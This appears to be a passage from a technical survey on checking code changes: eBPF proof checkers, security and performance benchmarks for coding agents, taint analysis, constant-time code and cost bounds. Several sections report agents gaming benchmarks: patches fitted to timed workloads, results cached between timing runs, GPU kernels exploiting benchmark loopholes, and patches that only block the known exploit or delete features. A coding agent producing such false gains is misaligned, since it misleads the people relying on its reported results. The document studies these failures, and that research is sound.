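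The kernel checks the solver's proof, so nobody has to trust the solver, but the checker has to be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and it accepted some proof steps without checking them. The researchers showed that a forged proof could make the verifier accept an unsafe program.

Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker, comes with proofs in Lean that it accepts only valid proofs, uses memory safely and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. On a set of 1,891 proofs, it accepted every one that BCF's checker had accepted, plus 16 valid ones that checker had rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast. Keel does not verify the code that generates the condition to be proved. If that code omits a way for a memory access to fail, the verifier could accept an unsafe program on the basis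 of a valid proof.

### Repairs written by language models

Programmers can ask a language model to repair a program the verifier has rejected. The verifier's error message often doesn't help much because it identifies the instruction where the analysis stopped, not the earlier one where the program lost the necessary information. In the collection of 235 rejections, the most common message had nine different causes. Zheng and colleagues built bpfix, a tool that searches the verifier's log for the point where the information disappeared and suggests what to restore.

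They then gave three models 75 faulty programs, with either the original log or bpfix's diagnosis. Each model had one attempt per program. A repair counted as successful only if the kernel loaded it and it passed tests of its intended behavior. The numbers of loaded repairs in this table were calculated from the published counts of failures at each stage.

| Model | Information provided | Loaded by the kernel | Passed all tests | Loaded but failed a test |
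|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | Original log | 53 | 22 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | bpfix diagnosis | 64 | 38 | 26 |
| GLM 5.2 | Original log | 64 | 28 | 36 |
| GLM 5.2 | bpfix diagnosis | 69 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original log | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | bpfix diagnosis | 22 | 8 | 14 |

When the two larger models worked from the original log, more than half of each model's repairs that the kernel loaded were wrong. The diagnosis helped every model, but many of the loaded repairs still failed. The experiment didn't include the strongest commercial models, which might do better, and it covered only repairs to existing programs.

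The verifier checks whether a program follows its safety rules, not whether it does what its author wanted, so these failures are not false acceptances. A model could get a rejected packet filter accepted by making it exit before the instruction that caused the rejection, but the filter would then do nothing useful. A firewall that drops every packet can also satisfy all the safety rules.

The verifier would also accept the faulty ring buffer with ten slots. After i ← (i + 1) AND 9, the known bits allow only 0, 1, 8 and 9, all valid slots. The program would load and run safely, but keep only the latest two readings instead of ten.

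## Security checks on code written by agents

The eBPF verifier works from a fixed list of safety rules. Most programs have no such list, and their security depends on what an attacker can make them do. Suppose a coding agent adds a page to a shop's website where customers enter an order code to see their order. The program puts the code into a database query:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = 'A17'

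This returns order A17, and a functional test confirms it. An attacker instead enters x' OR '1'='1, which turns the query into

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = 'x' OR '1'='1'

Since '1'='1' is always true, the database returns every customer's order. This attack is called SQL injection. The page does what the shop asked for, but it also exposes other customers' orders when it receives an input that no ordinary customer would type. Functional tests check the requested behaviour on ordinary inputs, so they rarely reveal this extra behaviour.

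### Scoring the same code for function and security

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how often agents write code that works but isn't secure. Vibe coding means describing a program to a language model and accepting the result with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 feature requests from open-source Python projects. In each case, a human programmer had written the feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The researchers built and scored each task in four steps:

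1. Return to the version just before the fix and delete the feature.
2. Have a language model write a request that describes the feature without giving any security guidance.
3. Give an agent the request and the project's code.
4. Run the project's functional tests on the agent's code, along with the tests that the developers added when they fixed the vulnerability.

They kept a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both. They also reviewed the security tests by hand and rewrote any that depended on one particular implementation.

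Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent frameworks. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five working solutions were vulnerable. No combination of model and framework produced code that was both working and secure for more than 12.9% of the tasks, even though the prompts included a general reminder about security. Telling SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid raised its rate of working and secure code from 11.8% to 15.1%.

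Newer models write more working code, but most of it still fails the security tests. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on SusVibes and averaged the results over three frameworks. GPT-5.4 produced working code for 68.8% of the tasks, and code that both worked and passed the security tests for 20.3%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 81.9% and 20.8%.

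*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) reports similar results from a larger benchmark. Its 450 tasks, based on 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages, range from filling in a function to rebuilding part of a project. Its security tests attack the running program and check whether the attack works. Many of the original tests only searched the program's text, so an agent could sometimes pass them by adding the right comment. The best of six agents, Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code for 25.1% of the tasks.

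The researchers then added a one-sentence reminder to the instructions, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The results without the reminder were calculated from the published changes.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
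| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

Three of the four models could evidently write much safer code than they did by default. Some of the researchers work on the Qwen team, which used Qwen3.8-Max to help write the tests and specifications, but that model's scores were unremarkable.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a file importer that reads YAML, a text format for settings and data. Kimi K3 used the YAML library's default loader, which lets a file's contents determine what kinds of object the program creates. It wrote 33 of its own checks and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the functional and security tests.

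The agents produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts on memory safety tasks, their best category, and in 0.7% on information exposure tasks, their worst. Wu and colleagues explain that a bounds check is part of writing good code, whereas deciding what data to withhold requires a policy that the request doesn't include. Low scores on such tasks may therefore be partly due to missing information in the request.

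Neither benchmark measures how often agents write vulnerable code in general, because both include only features that someone had already got wrong. Wu and colleagues also favoured the harder cases. But the security tests check for only one known vulnerability per task, so code that passes may contain others.

### Following user input to a database query

A project that has just asked for a new feature has no known vulnerability to test for. Scanners such as CodeQL can look for common kinds of fault without running the program. One of their main methods is taint analysis, a form of static analysis that tracks which values an attacker could influence. It relies on three lists:

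- Sources are places where outside data enters the program, such as a web form.
- Sinks are operations that are dangerous with such data, such as running a database query.
- Sanitisers are functions that make the data safe for a particular kind of sink.

The analysis marks data from a source as tainted and follows it through the program. If tainted data reaches a sink without passing through a suitable sanitiser, the scanner raises an alert. In the shop's program, one function reads the order code and another builds the query:

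| Code | What the analysis records |
|---|---|
| code = form("code") | The form is a source, so code is tainted |
| q = build(code) | A tainted value enters the function build |
| Inside build: return "SELECT … code = '" + code + "'" | Joining text to a tainted value gives a tainted result |
| run(q) | q is tainted and run is a sink, so the scanner raises an alert |

To follow data across functions, the scanner can summarise each function once and reuse the summary wherever the program calls that function. The summary for build would be "the result is tainted if the argument is".

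The usual repair is a parameterised query, which sends the query text "WHERE code = ?" and the order code to the database separately. The database treats the order code as data, even if it contains quotation marks. The scanner raises no alert because the tainted value never enters the query text.

A scanner falsely accepts unsafe code if it loses track of tainted data. Suppose `build` passes the order code to a text-formatting library that the scanner can't analyse and has no summary for. If the scanner assumes the library's result is clean, the alert disappears but the attack still works. It could instead assume that every unknown function returns tainted data, but this would cause more false alarms.

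The scanner rejects safe code if it doesn't recognise a safeguard. Suppose the programmer writes a function, `check`, that stops with an error unless the order code contains only letters and digits. The attacker can't break out of the quoted text without a quotation mark, so the query is safe. But `check` isn't on the list of sanitisers, so the scanner still raises an alert. The programmer can add it, but `check` then becomes part of the trusted base, and any mistake in it can make the scanner miss real attacks.

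### Showing only new alerts

A scanner may raise hundreds of alerts on an old project, many of them false, so teams often scan the program before and after a change and show reviewers only new alerts. This keeps the list short, but it can hide the removal of a safeguard.

Suppose the team has dismissed the alert on the shop's query because `check` makes the query safe. A year later, an agent tidying up the form-handling code deletes the call to `check`. The scanner raises the same alert, along the same path from the form to the query. The alert is now correct, but nobody sees it because it matches the one the team dismissed.

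The problem could also be missed if the scanner did recognise `check`. Deleting the call would then create a new alert at the query, but the query may be in a file the agent didn't touch, and a tool that shows only alerts on changed lines would leave it out. A team can reduce both risks by reopening dismissed alerts when the code they depend on changes, and by keeping a test that enters `x' OR '1'='1`.

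### How much scanner alerts help an agent

Detection and false-alarm rates depend heavily on which faults and projects a study includes. Le and colleagues instead measured whether CodeQL's alerts help a model repair its own code. GPT-5.4 mini wrote solutions to the tasks in CWEval, a benchmark of short security-sensitive programs, then revised them over five rounds using feedback from one of four checks. The researchers used hidden tests to count the programs that both worked and were secure.

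| Source of feedback | Change in programs the check accepted | Change in programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Model-written attacks with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

CodeQL's alerts led to small but real improvements. The size of these improvements also depends on how well the model used the alerts, so it does not measure CodeQL's detection rate. The model that read the code accepted many more programs after revision, but the hidden tests showed no improvement. Revising code until a model approves it can therefore fail to make the code more secure.

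FALCON, a system by Le and colleagues, has a model write attack scripts without predicting the correct results. It then runs the scripts and checks the record of each run for evidence of harm. It looks first for crashes, then applies 21 fixed rules, and uses a model only for cases still unclear. It also discards scripts that fake an attack, for example by replacing the function they should test. Recorded runs are easier to judge than code. GPT-5.2 correctly judged 88% of recorded runs but only 61% of programs it read. Even so, FALCON raised GPT-5.4's share of working, secure code on SusVibes only from 20.3% to 25.3%.

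### Patches that stop only the known exploit

Replaying the attack should make a patch for a known vulnerability easier to check, but it shows only that one input no longer works. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair*, a 2025 survey, cites earlier research that found about 12% of security patches defective. Of all patches, 7% didn't fully fix the vulnerability and 5% introduced a new one.

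*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent's patch for mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. The mruby compiler should pack a function's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more. For one kind of assignment, two extra arguments count towards the 15, but the compiler did not count them and left the arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory out of bounds.

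The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent added a check where the crash occurred to confirm that the value was an array. This stopped the known exploit, but a similar assignment to an array still caused an out-of-bounds read. If the first argument was an array, the check passed and the program silently used the wrong arguments.

To find such patches, Shen and colleagues built 213 tasks from vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They chose cases where the correct fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. They also moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code, because about a quarter of agents' patches on an earlier benchmark closely resembled the developers' own. This suggests the models had memorised some fixes.

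The researchers used fuzzing to generate two sets of inputs for each task. One set triggers the original vulnerability in different ways, and a correct patch must stop all of them. The other set is harmless, and on these inputs the patched program must give the same output as the program with a reference patch, without new memory errors. The patched program must also pass the project's unit tests. Atlantis, in the table below, won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US research agency DARPA ran for automated security systems.

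| Agent | Stops the known exploit | Stops all the variants | Preserves other behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

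Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the known exploit but failed another check, 41 added an incomplete check near where the program crashed. Other agents removed the feature that contained the fault. One deleted all of a network-monitoring program's code for extracting information about encrypted connections.

The choice of tasks makes these failure rates higher than they would be for typical vulnerabilities. Still, the stricter checks seem to identify real faults. Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 Codex patches that failed only the comparison of outputs and judged every one incorrect. The checks miss some faults, since 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the underlying problem unfixed.

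Comparing outputs requires a reference patch, as PatchDiff does, and none exists for a new vulnerability. Using the vulnerable program as the reference could reject a correct patch that changes the output on some harmless inputs. Developers' tests can help because they record the intended behavior. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, whose range function crashed on range(9.9, []). A patch that rejects every mixture of numbers and other types stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it also breaks range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is meant to accept. Only the test that came with the developers' fix detects this.

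### Faults that appear only when two runs are compared

Some vulnerabilities don't produce a wrong output on any input. One SusVibes task is to write Django's password-checking function. If an account has no usable password, the secure version performs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned the correct answer immediately, so the login page responded faster for these accounts than for usernames that didn't exist. By comparing response times, an attacker could find out which usernames were real.

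Cryptographic code has to avoid such differences wherever it handles a secret. Suppose a program compares a 16-byte secret s with a guess g, one byte at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. By measuring the time, an attacker can find each byte in at most 256 guesses, or 4,096 guesses for the whole secret, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. (In practice, the attacker has to repeat each measurement to average out noise.)

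The usual defence is constant-time code. Let T(p, s) be the list of branches a program takes and memory addresses it uses, given public input p and secret s. The code is constant-time if

T(p, s₁) = T(p, s₂) for every p and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂

Addresses matter because a processor reads recently used memory faster. A safe comparison starts with d = 0 and applies

d ← d OR (sᵢ XOR gᵢ)

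to all 16 bytes, then accepts the guess if d is still 0. It takes the same path through the loop whatever the secret is.

To check this property, a verifier can run two copies of the code with the same public input and different secrets, and search for a case where their branches or memory addresses differ. Taint analysis, which takes less computation, treats the secret as the source and branch conditions and memory addresses as the sinks. It may reject harmless code, such as a branch on a value that is calculated from the secret but is always the same.

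An optimising compiler can undo the defence. Once d is non-zero, it stays non-zero, so the compiler could stop the loop early without changing the result. Alive2 compares results and memory, not timing, so a check of this kind could accept the rewrite. Programmers sometimes prevent this rewrite by passing d through an empty piece of assembly code, which the compiler must assume might change d. A more reliable solution is to prove, for each optimisation, that if two runs of the old code have the same T, so do the corresponding runs of the new code. A team can also avoid trusting the compiler by checking the compiled machine code directly. Either way, the team still has to trust the processor, because some instructions, such as division, can take longer for some numbers than for others.

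### Making an agent commit to its assumptions

Agents can also look for vulnerabilities themselves. In *CWE-bench* (2026), which asks them to find and repair faults that researchers inserted into real projects, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67% of the tasks at the first attempt. But when an agent reports that code is secure, it is hard to know what it assumed. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Augur*, address this by turning the agent's assumptions into assertions that a fuzzer tries to break. Their system, CODE-AUGUR, works in five steps:

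1. An agent reads the project and describes what an attacker could control.
2. It examines the code piece by piece. If a piece looks vulnerable, the agent records a suspected fault. If it looks secure, the agent writes the invariant behind that judgement into the program as an assertion.
3. A fuzzer searches for an input that violates the assertion. For some numerical conditions, it also measures how close each input comes to a violation.
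4. When an assertion fails, a language model decides whether the program is at fault or the invariant was too strict. If the invariant was too strict, the agent revises it.
5. The system confirms each suspected fault with an input that an attacker could supply.

One example comes from Little CMS, a library that converts colours between devices. A conversion has a pixel format and a colour space, which must have the same number of channels, such as three for red, green and blue. A guard function appears to enforce this, but it accepts a special "any" type without comparing the numbers. An attacker can therefore create a conversion with 13 channels in one and a single channel in the other. The failure happens later, when the program tries to read 13 channels from a 4-byte block of memory.

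An agent that trusts the guard would judge the code secure. CODE-AUGUR can record that judgement as "the two channel counts are equal", and the fuzzer only has to make the counts differ. This is easier than reaching the memory error, which also requires the faulty conversion to get through several later steps.

Luo and colleagues compared the system with Claude Code and Atlantis on two sets of real projects, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for all three. This table combines the sets:

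| System | Known faults found | Additional faults found | Average cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-AUGUR | 41 of 63 | 76 | $45.41 |
| Claude Code | 42 of 63 | 38 | $16.04 |
| Atlantis | 34 of 61 | 31 | $73.90 |

CODE-AUGUR found no more of the known faults than Claude Code, so its advantage lies entirely in the other faults it found. It cost nearly three times as much, and the comparison doesn't show what Claude Code would find with the same budget. Of CODE-AUGUR's 117 findings, 45 came from broken assertions, 54 from the agent's reading of the code, and 18 from ordinary crashes during fuzzing. In separate audits of seven projects, the system found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 16 of which developers have confirmed or fixed.

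Fuzzing an assertion without finding a violation does not prove that it always holds, and the model can misclassify a real violation as harmless. The assertions are still useful after the audit because later versions of the program can be tested against them.

The history of gpsd, a program that reads GPS receivers, shows how this could help. It stores satellite data in an array with 184 entries, and CODE-AUGUR inferred that the count of visible satellites must never exceed 184. Many parts of gpsd copied this count from incoming data without checking it. After a report of an out-of-bounds read, the developers limited one loop that used the count. This stopped the reported error, but CODE-AUGUR's assertion would still have failed, because gpsd kept storing counts that were too large. Over the next four months, the developers added limits to about ten of the parts that set the count. They then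 found that one type of receiver could legitimately report 230 satellites, so they enlarged the array.

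## Time and memory limits for a changed program

If one request can keep a server busy for an hour or fill its memory, an attacker can use it to block everyone else from the server. This is a denial-of-service attack, and a code change can make one possible without altering any output. To detect this, a verifier has to check how much time and memory the new version uses.

Let C_old(x) and C_new(x) be the cost of the two versions on input x, in seconds, processor steps or bytes. "The new version is faster" can then stand for three different claims:

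| Claim | In symbols | How to support it |
|---|---|---|
| It was faster on the measured runs | C_new(x) < C_old(x) for each x tried | Timing |
| It is never slower by more than t | C_new(x) − C_old(x) ≤ t for every permitted x | Differential cost analysis |
| It always finishes within a limit L | C_new(x) ≤ L for every permitted x | Worst-case analysis |

Timing supports only the claim about measured runs. One slow run can refute either of the other claims, but no number of fast runs can prove them, just as passing tests can't prove equivalence. Unlike ordinary test results, timings also depend on how busy the machine is. The same program can take longer on the same input, so timing every input would still not cover every state of the machine.

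A limit on the time or memory a change adds is a different guarantee from a limit on the total. A new version that takes 9 milliseconds meets a 10-millisecond limit on total time, even if the old version took only 2. But if the old version always finishes within time L and the change adds at most t, the new version always finishes within L + t.

### How benchmarks time an agent's patch

Several benchmarks test how well coding agents can speed up open-source projects. In each task, a human expert has already made the same code faster, and the benchmark compares the agent's patch with the expert's.

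*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 code optimization tasks from 10 projects. A patch succeeds if it passes checks on its outputs and reaches at least 95% of the speed-up an expert achieved. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude 4.0, wrote correct patches for 70% of the tasks but succeeded on fewer than 5%.

Averaging speedups across tests with a geometric mean can hide an overall slowdown. Suppose a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of the two speedups, 1,000 and 0.1, is 10, which looks like a large gain. But if each test used to take one second, the two together now take about 10 seconds instead of 2. GSO uses the harmonic mean, which is about 0.2 here and correctly shows the fivefold slowdown.

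*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. In each task, the agent gets a project and a slow script, and has to make the script run faster while the project's tests still pass. Its score is its speed-up divided by the expert's. If the expert made the script five times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the score is 1.2 / 5, or 0.24. A patch that fails a test counts as no speed-up. The table shows the overall score and what happened to each model's patches.

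| Model | Score | Failed tests | Correct, but slower than before | Faster than before, but not than the expert | Faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.225 | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 14% | 3% | 36% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on just over half the tasks, but its overall score was equivalent to about a seventh of the expert's speed-up. The score is low because it is a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the worst results. An agent that matched the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and got the minimum score of 0.001 on the last one would score 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33, overall.

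Chen, Sun and colleagues (July 2026) found in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that ten of 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a submission's score. Eight submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order. The scores also understate how close agents come to the experts. On 384 of 450 tasks from the two benchmarks, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the expert's patch, though no single agent did so on that many.

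In the same study, Chen and colleagues added a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, and tested whether the experts' own speed-ups hold on other machines. They ran the patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine and applied each benchmark's original rule for what counts as a real gain.

| Benchmark | Rule for a real gain | Tasks | Faster in all 12 runs | Met the rule in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
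| GSO | Usually at least 1.2 times as fast | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | More than 5% faster, by a statistical test on 20 timings | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | Average saving above twice the standard deviation | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf did worst because its median change in running time was only 0.03%, far less than the timings varied from run to run. It times the projects' ordinary unit tests, which may hardly use the code that the expert made faster. Even on the other two benchmarks, some patches by human experts made the program slower on at least one run, so a measured speed-up should always be reported with the machine and workload that produced it.

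### Speed-ups that disappear outside the test

An agent can also shorten the measured time without making the program faster. In SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues saw patches that relied on the exact array shapes in the timed script. One patch made a function return a table unchanged instead of applying a calculation to each group of rows. While building the benchmark, the researchers also found agents trying to save results from one timing run for the next, and added checks to reject patches that did this. *PerfAgent* (2026) points out that SWE-fficiency, unlike GSO, has no hidden tests. A SWE-fficiency agent can therefore see the workload that decides its score.

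Hidden tests don't remove the problem. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare GSO patches with the experts' patches and the tests, and took a majority vote over several verdicts. It judged that 30% of a model's attempts, on average, were false gains, and that 18% of all attempts were false gains that passed the correctness tests. The judge can be wrong, though the researchers adjusted it after checking hundreds of its positive verdicts by hand. Requiring 95% of the expert's speed-up filters out many of these patches, and the GSO leaderboard now has a column that penalises the rest.

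It isn't always clear what counts as a false gain, because a company that runs the same job every night may want code tuned to that job. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, suggest replacing the test data with equivalent data and checking whether the speed-up remains. They gave newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 12 programs that were correct but deliberately slow. Some of the largest speed-ups came from code fitted to the benchmark's validation procedure, so the researchers discarded those results and reran the tasks under stricter rules. The remaining results still varied widely. Opus 4.7 made a text processor 23.5 times faster in one agent framework and 1.04 times faster in another, with one run in each.

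The most extreme published cases involve GPU kernels. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, a figure that Zhang and colleagues repeat in their paper on LARK. Lange and Sun's team at Sakana AI had used their own system to produce the kernels for KernelBench. The kernels passed the benchmark's checks, but the speed-ups came from loopholes in it. When the researchers excluded every affected task, the system's average speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

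Later benchmarks check for such cases directly. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of all submissions. The most common fault was calculating with lower numerical precision than the task required. Other kernels interfered with the timing or returned stored results.

A real speed-up in one part of a program can also have little effect on the whole program's speed. If a kernel takes a quarter of the running time and becomes 6.6 times as fast, the program's running time falls to 0.75 + 0.25 / 6.6, or 0.79, of what it was, so the program is only 1.27 times as fast. *FastKernels* (2026) measured this effect in systems that run neural networks, where kernel speed-ups of up to 6.6 times made the whole system at most 1.25 times as fast.

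### Bounding the cost that a change can add

*Differential Cost Analysis with Simultaneous Potentials and Anti-potentials* (Žikelić, Bolignano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to prove that a change never adds more than a given amount t to a program's cost. The method computes an upper bound on the new version's cost and a lower bound on the old version's cost. The cost increase is at most the first bound minus the second, so it is enough to prove that this difference never exceeds t.

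Suppose the old version runs a loop of n steps and the new one runs a loop of n + 5 steps, and each step costs 1. The upper bound for the new version is n + 5, the lower bound for the old one is n, and the difference is

(n + 5) − n = 5

This proves t = 5 for every n, even though neither version has a fixed limit on its total cost.

Both bounds have to refer to the same input. Inputs might range from n = 0 to n = 100, for example. If an analyser reduced each version to a single number, it would find that the new version uses at most 105 units (when n is 100) and the old one at least 0 (when n is 0). It would then report t = 105, which is valid but far too high, because n can't be 100 and 0 at once.

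To prove an upper bound, the method gives each state of the new program a number called a potential, which bounds the time or memory the rest of the run can use. After i steps of the loop, the potential is n + 5 − i. Every step must reduce the potential by at least the amount the step uses, and the potential must not be negative at the end. Here each step uses 1 unit and reduces the potential by 1, and the potential reaches 0 when the loop ends. The loop therefore uses at most n + 5 units, the starting potential.

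The old program gets an anti-potential, n − i, which follows the opposite rules. No step may reduce it by more than the step costs, and it must be zero or less at the end. Its starting value, n, is therefore a lower bound on the cost.

To find these formulas automatically, the tool starts from a template such as pn + qi + r, where p, q and r are unknown numbers. It turns the rules into constraints on the unknowns, and a solver looks for the solution with the smallest t. For the new loop, the solver would find p = 1, q = −1 and r = 5. A negative t proves a speed-up. If t = −3, for example, the new version takes at least three fewer steps on every input.

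With nested loops, often no constant t bounds the difference between the two versions. In an example from Žikelić and colleagues, a program compares every item in a list of length a with every item in a list of length b. The old version uses 1 unit per pair, or ab in total. The new version swaps the inner and outer loops and uses 2 units per pair, or 2ab. The difference is ab, which grows without limit as the lists get longer. If neither list can have more than 100 items, t = 10,000 works. Without such a limit, the method can still check a formula that the programmer proposes, such as "at most ab extra".

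Swapping the loops would cause problems for a method that matches each step of the old program with a step in the new one. Žikelić and colleagues avoid this by finding a separate bound for each version, but their tool searches for both bounds at the same time to keep t small.

The method needs a cost model that assigns a cost to each operation. If every step costs 1, the result is a number of steps, which is a poor guide to running time in seconds. Both versions must terminate, and the method handles only numerical programs with polynomial arithmetic. Žikelić and colleagues prove that a suitable potential and anti-potential exist for every valid constant t. However, the tool searches only for polynomials that fit its template, so it can miss them. Failure to find a t therefore doesn't show that the change is slow.

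### Worst-case execution time

An airbag controller has to respond within milliseconds every time, however fast it is on average. Engineers who build such embedded systems, meaning computers that form part of a machine, use worst-case execution time analysis to calculate a limit for a particular program on a particular processor. A typical analysis has four steps:

1. Divide the compiled machine code into blocks of instructions and find the possible jumps between them.
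2. Find the maximum number of passes through each loop, or ask the programmer for it.
3. Use a model of the processor to calculate the longest time that each block can take.
4. Find the path through the blocks with the greatest total time.

Suppose a program takes 15 processor cycles to start and then runs a loop at most 10 times, with each pass taking either 20 or 50 cycles depending on a branch. The analysis gives a bound of 15 + 10 × 50, or 515 cycles. If the slow branch can run only on the first pass, the true maximum is 15 + 50 + 9 × 20, or 245 cycles. The bound of 515 is safe but more than twice as high as necessary, and lowering it requires the analyser to infer this restriction on the branch or the programmer to supply it. The analysis also needs a maximum number of passes to give any bound.

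Caches can make time bounds much looser. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a read takes 4 cycles if the data is in the cache and 200 if it isn't. A program that makes 1,000 reads and misses the cache on 10 of them needs 5,960 cycles for those reads. If the analyser can't show that any of the data will be in the cache, it has to allow 200,000 cycles, about 34 times as many. Analysers use abstract interpretation to track which data must be in the cache at each point, but they lose precision when an address depends on the input.

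Many modern processors also run instructions out of order and guess which way a branch will go. On some of them, a cache miss can sometimes make the whole program finish sooner, because it changes the order of later instructions. When the analyser can't determine whether a read will miss, it therefore has to consider both outcomes instead of assuming a miss, and 20 such reads give more than a million combinations. On a chip with several cores, programs on the other cores compete for the same memory, so the running time also depends on code outside the analysis. For these reasons, engineers often choose simpler processors for safety-critical work or reserve part of the cache for one program.

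A bound can also go out of date without any edit to the function it covers. A change elsewhere in the program may move the function to different memory addresses, where it competes with other code for space in the cache. Engineers must then repeat the analysis on the newly compiled program. Some teams instead add a margin to the longest time they have measured, but the true worst case may be longer than that measurement, and they have no proof that the margin covers the difference.

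Other verifiers count steps, so they don't need a processor model. LARK proves that a GPU kernel finishes within a stated number of steps. Like the eBPF verifier's instruction limit, this bound guarantees that the program ends but doesn't give a time in seconds.

### Limits on memory

Žikelić and colleagues' definition of cost also covers memory, which, unlike time, a program can recover. If allocating a byte costs 1 and releasing it costs −1, the total at the end shows how much memory the program failed to release, but not its peak use. Suppose a change makes a program read a whole file at once instead of one line at a time. Both versions may release everything, so the difference at the end is zero, but the new version can run out of memory during the run. A memory limit therefore needs a bound that holds at every point in the run.

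Such a bound can be simple to calculate for the stack, where a program keeps the working data of the functions it is running. If a main function uses 64 bytes and calls one that uses 128, which calls one that uses 32, the program needs 224 bytes of stack. The analyser adds up the stack use along every possible chain of calls and takes the largest total. It cannot produce a bound if a function can call itself and nobody has supplied a maximum depth.

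Speed and memory often conflict. Ma and colleagues found that agents tended to add caches and special fast paths, while experts reduced the work needed for each item. A cache that keeps every result makes repeated requests faster, but it grows with every new request unless the program deletes old entries. A short timing test would show the speedup but might end long before memory ran out. SWE-fficiency scores only running time, and Ma and colleagues leave scoring time and memory together to future work.

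### Faster on average, slow on a chosen input

A web server might store the names in a request in a balanced search tree, which finds a name among 100,000 with about 17 comparisons. An agent replaces the tree with a hash table, which calculates a slot number from each name and compares the name only with others in the same slot, usually one or two. Both versions produce the same results, and the new one is faster on ordinary requests.

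But an attacker who knows how the program calculates slot numbers can send 100,000 different names that all belong in one slot. If the program compares each new name with all the earlier ones, it makes

100,000 × 99,999 / 2

comparisons, or about 5 billion. The tree would need about 1.7 million for the same names. Random test data would almost never contain such a request, so a benchmark would report a speed-up and a test suite would find nothing wrong.

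A sound analysis of running time would have to allow for all the names landing in one slot, so it would report that the time can grow with the square of the number of names. The programmer could then limit the number of names in a request, which limits the worst case. The programmer could also mix a secret random number into the slot calculation, so an attacker can't predict which names will collide. This makes a slow request very unlikely but doesn't rule it out, so a system with a strict deadline would still need the limit or the tree.

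## Changes delivered with a machine-checked proof

It can take hours of computation to find a proof that a property, such as a limit on running time, holds for every input. In most of the systems described so far, the verifier has to find the proof. The author of a change can instead find it and send it with the code, so that the receiver only has to check it.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried this with packet filters, small programs that select which network packets an application receives. They wrote filters in assembly language and attached to each a proof that it satisfied the kernel's safety rules. The kernel took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check a proof, then ran the filter with no further checks. These filters were faster than ones written for the original Berkeley Packet Filter (the ancestor of eBPF), which checked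 memory accesses while a filter ran.

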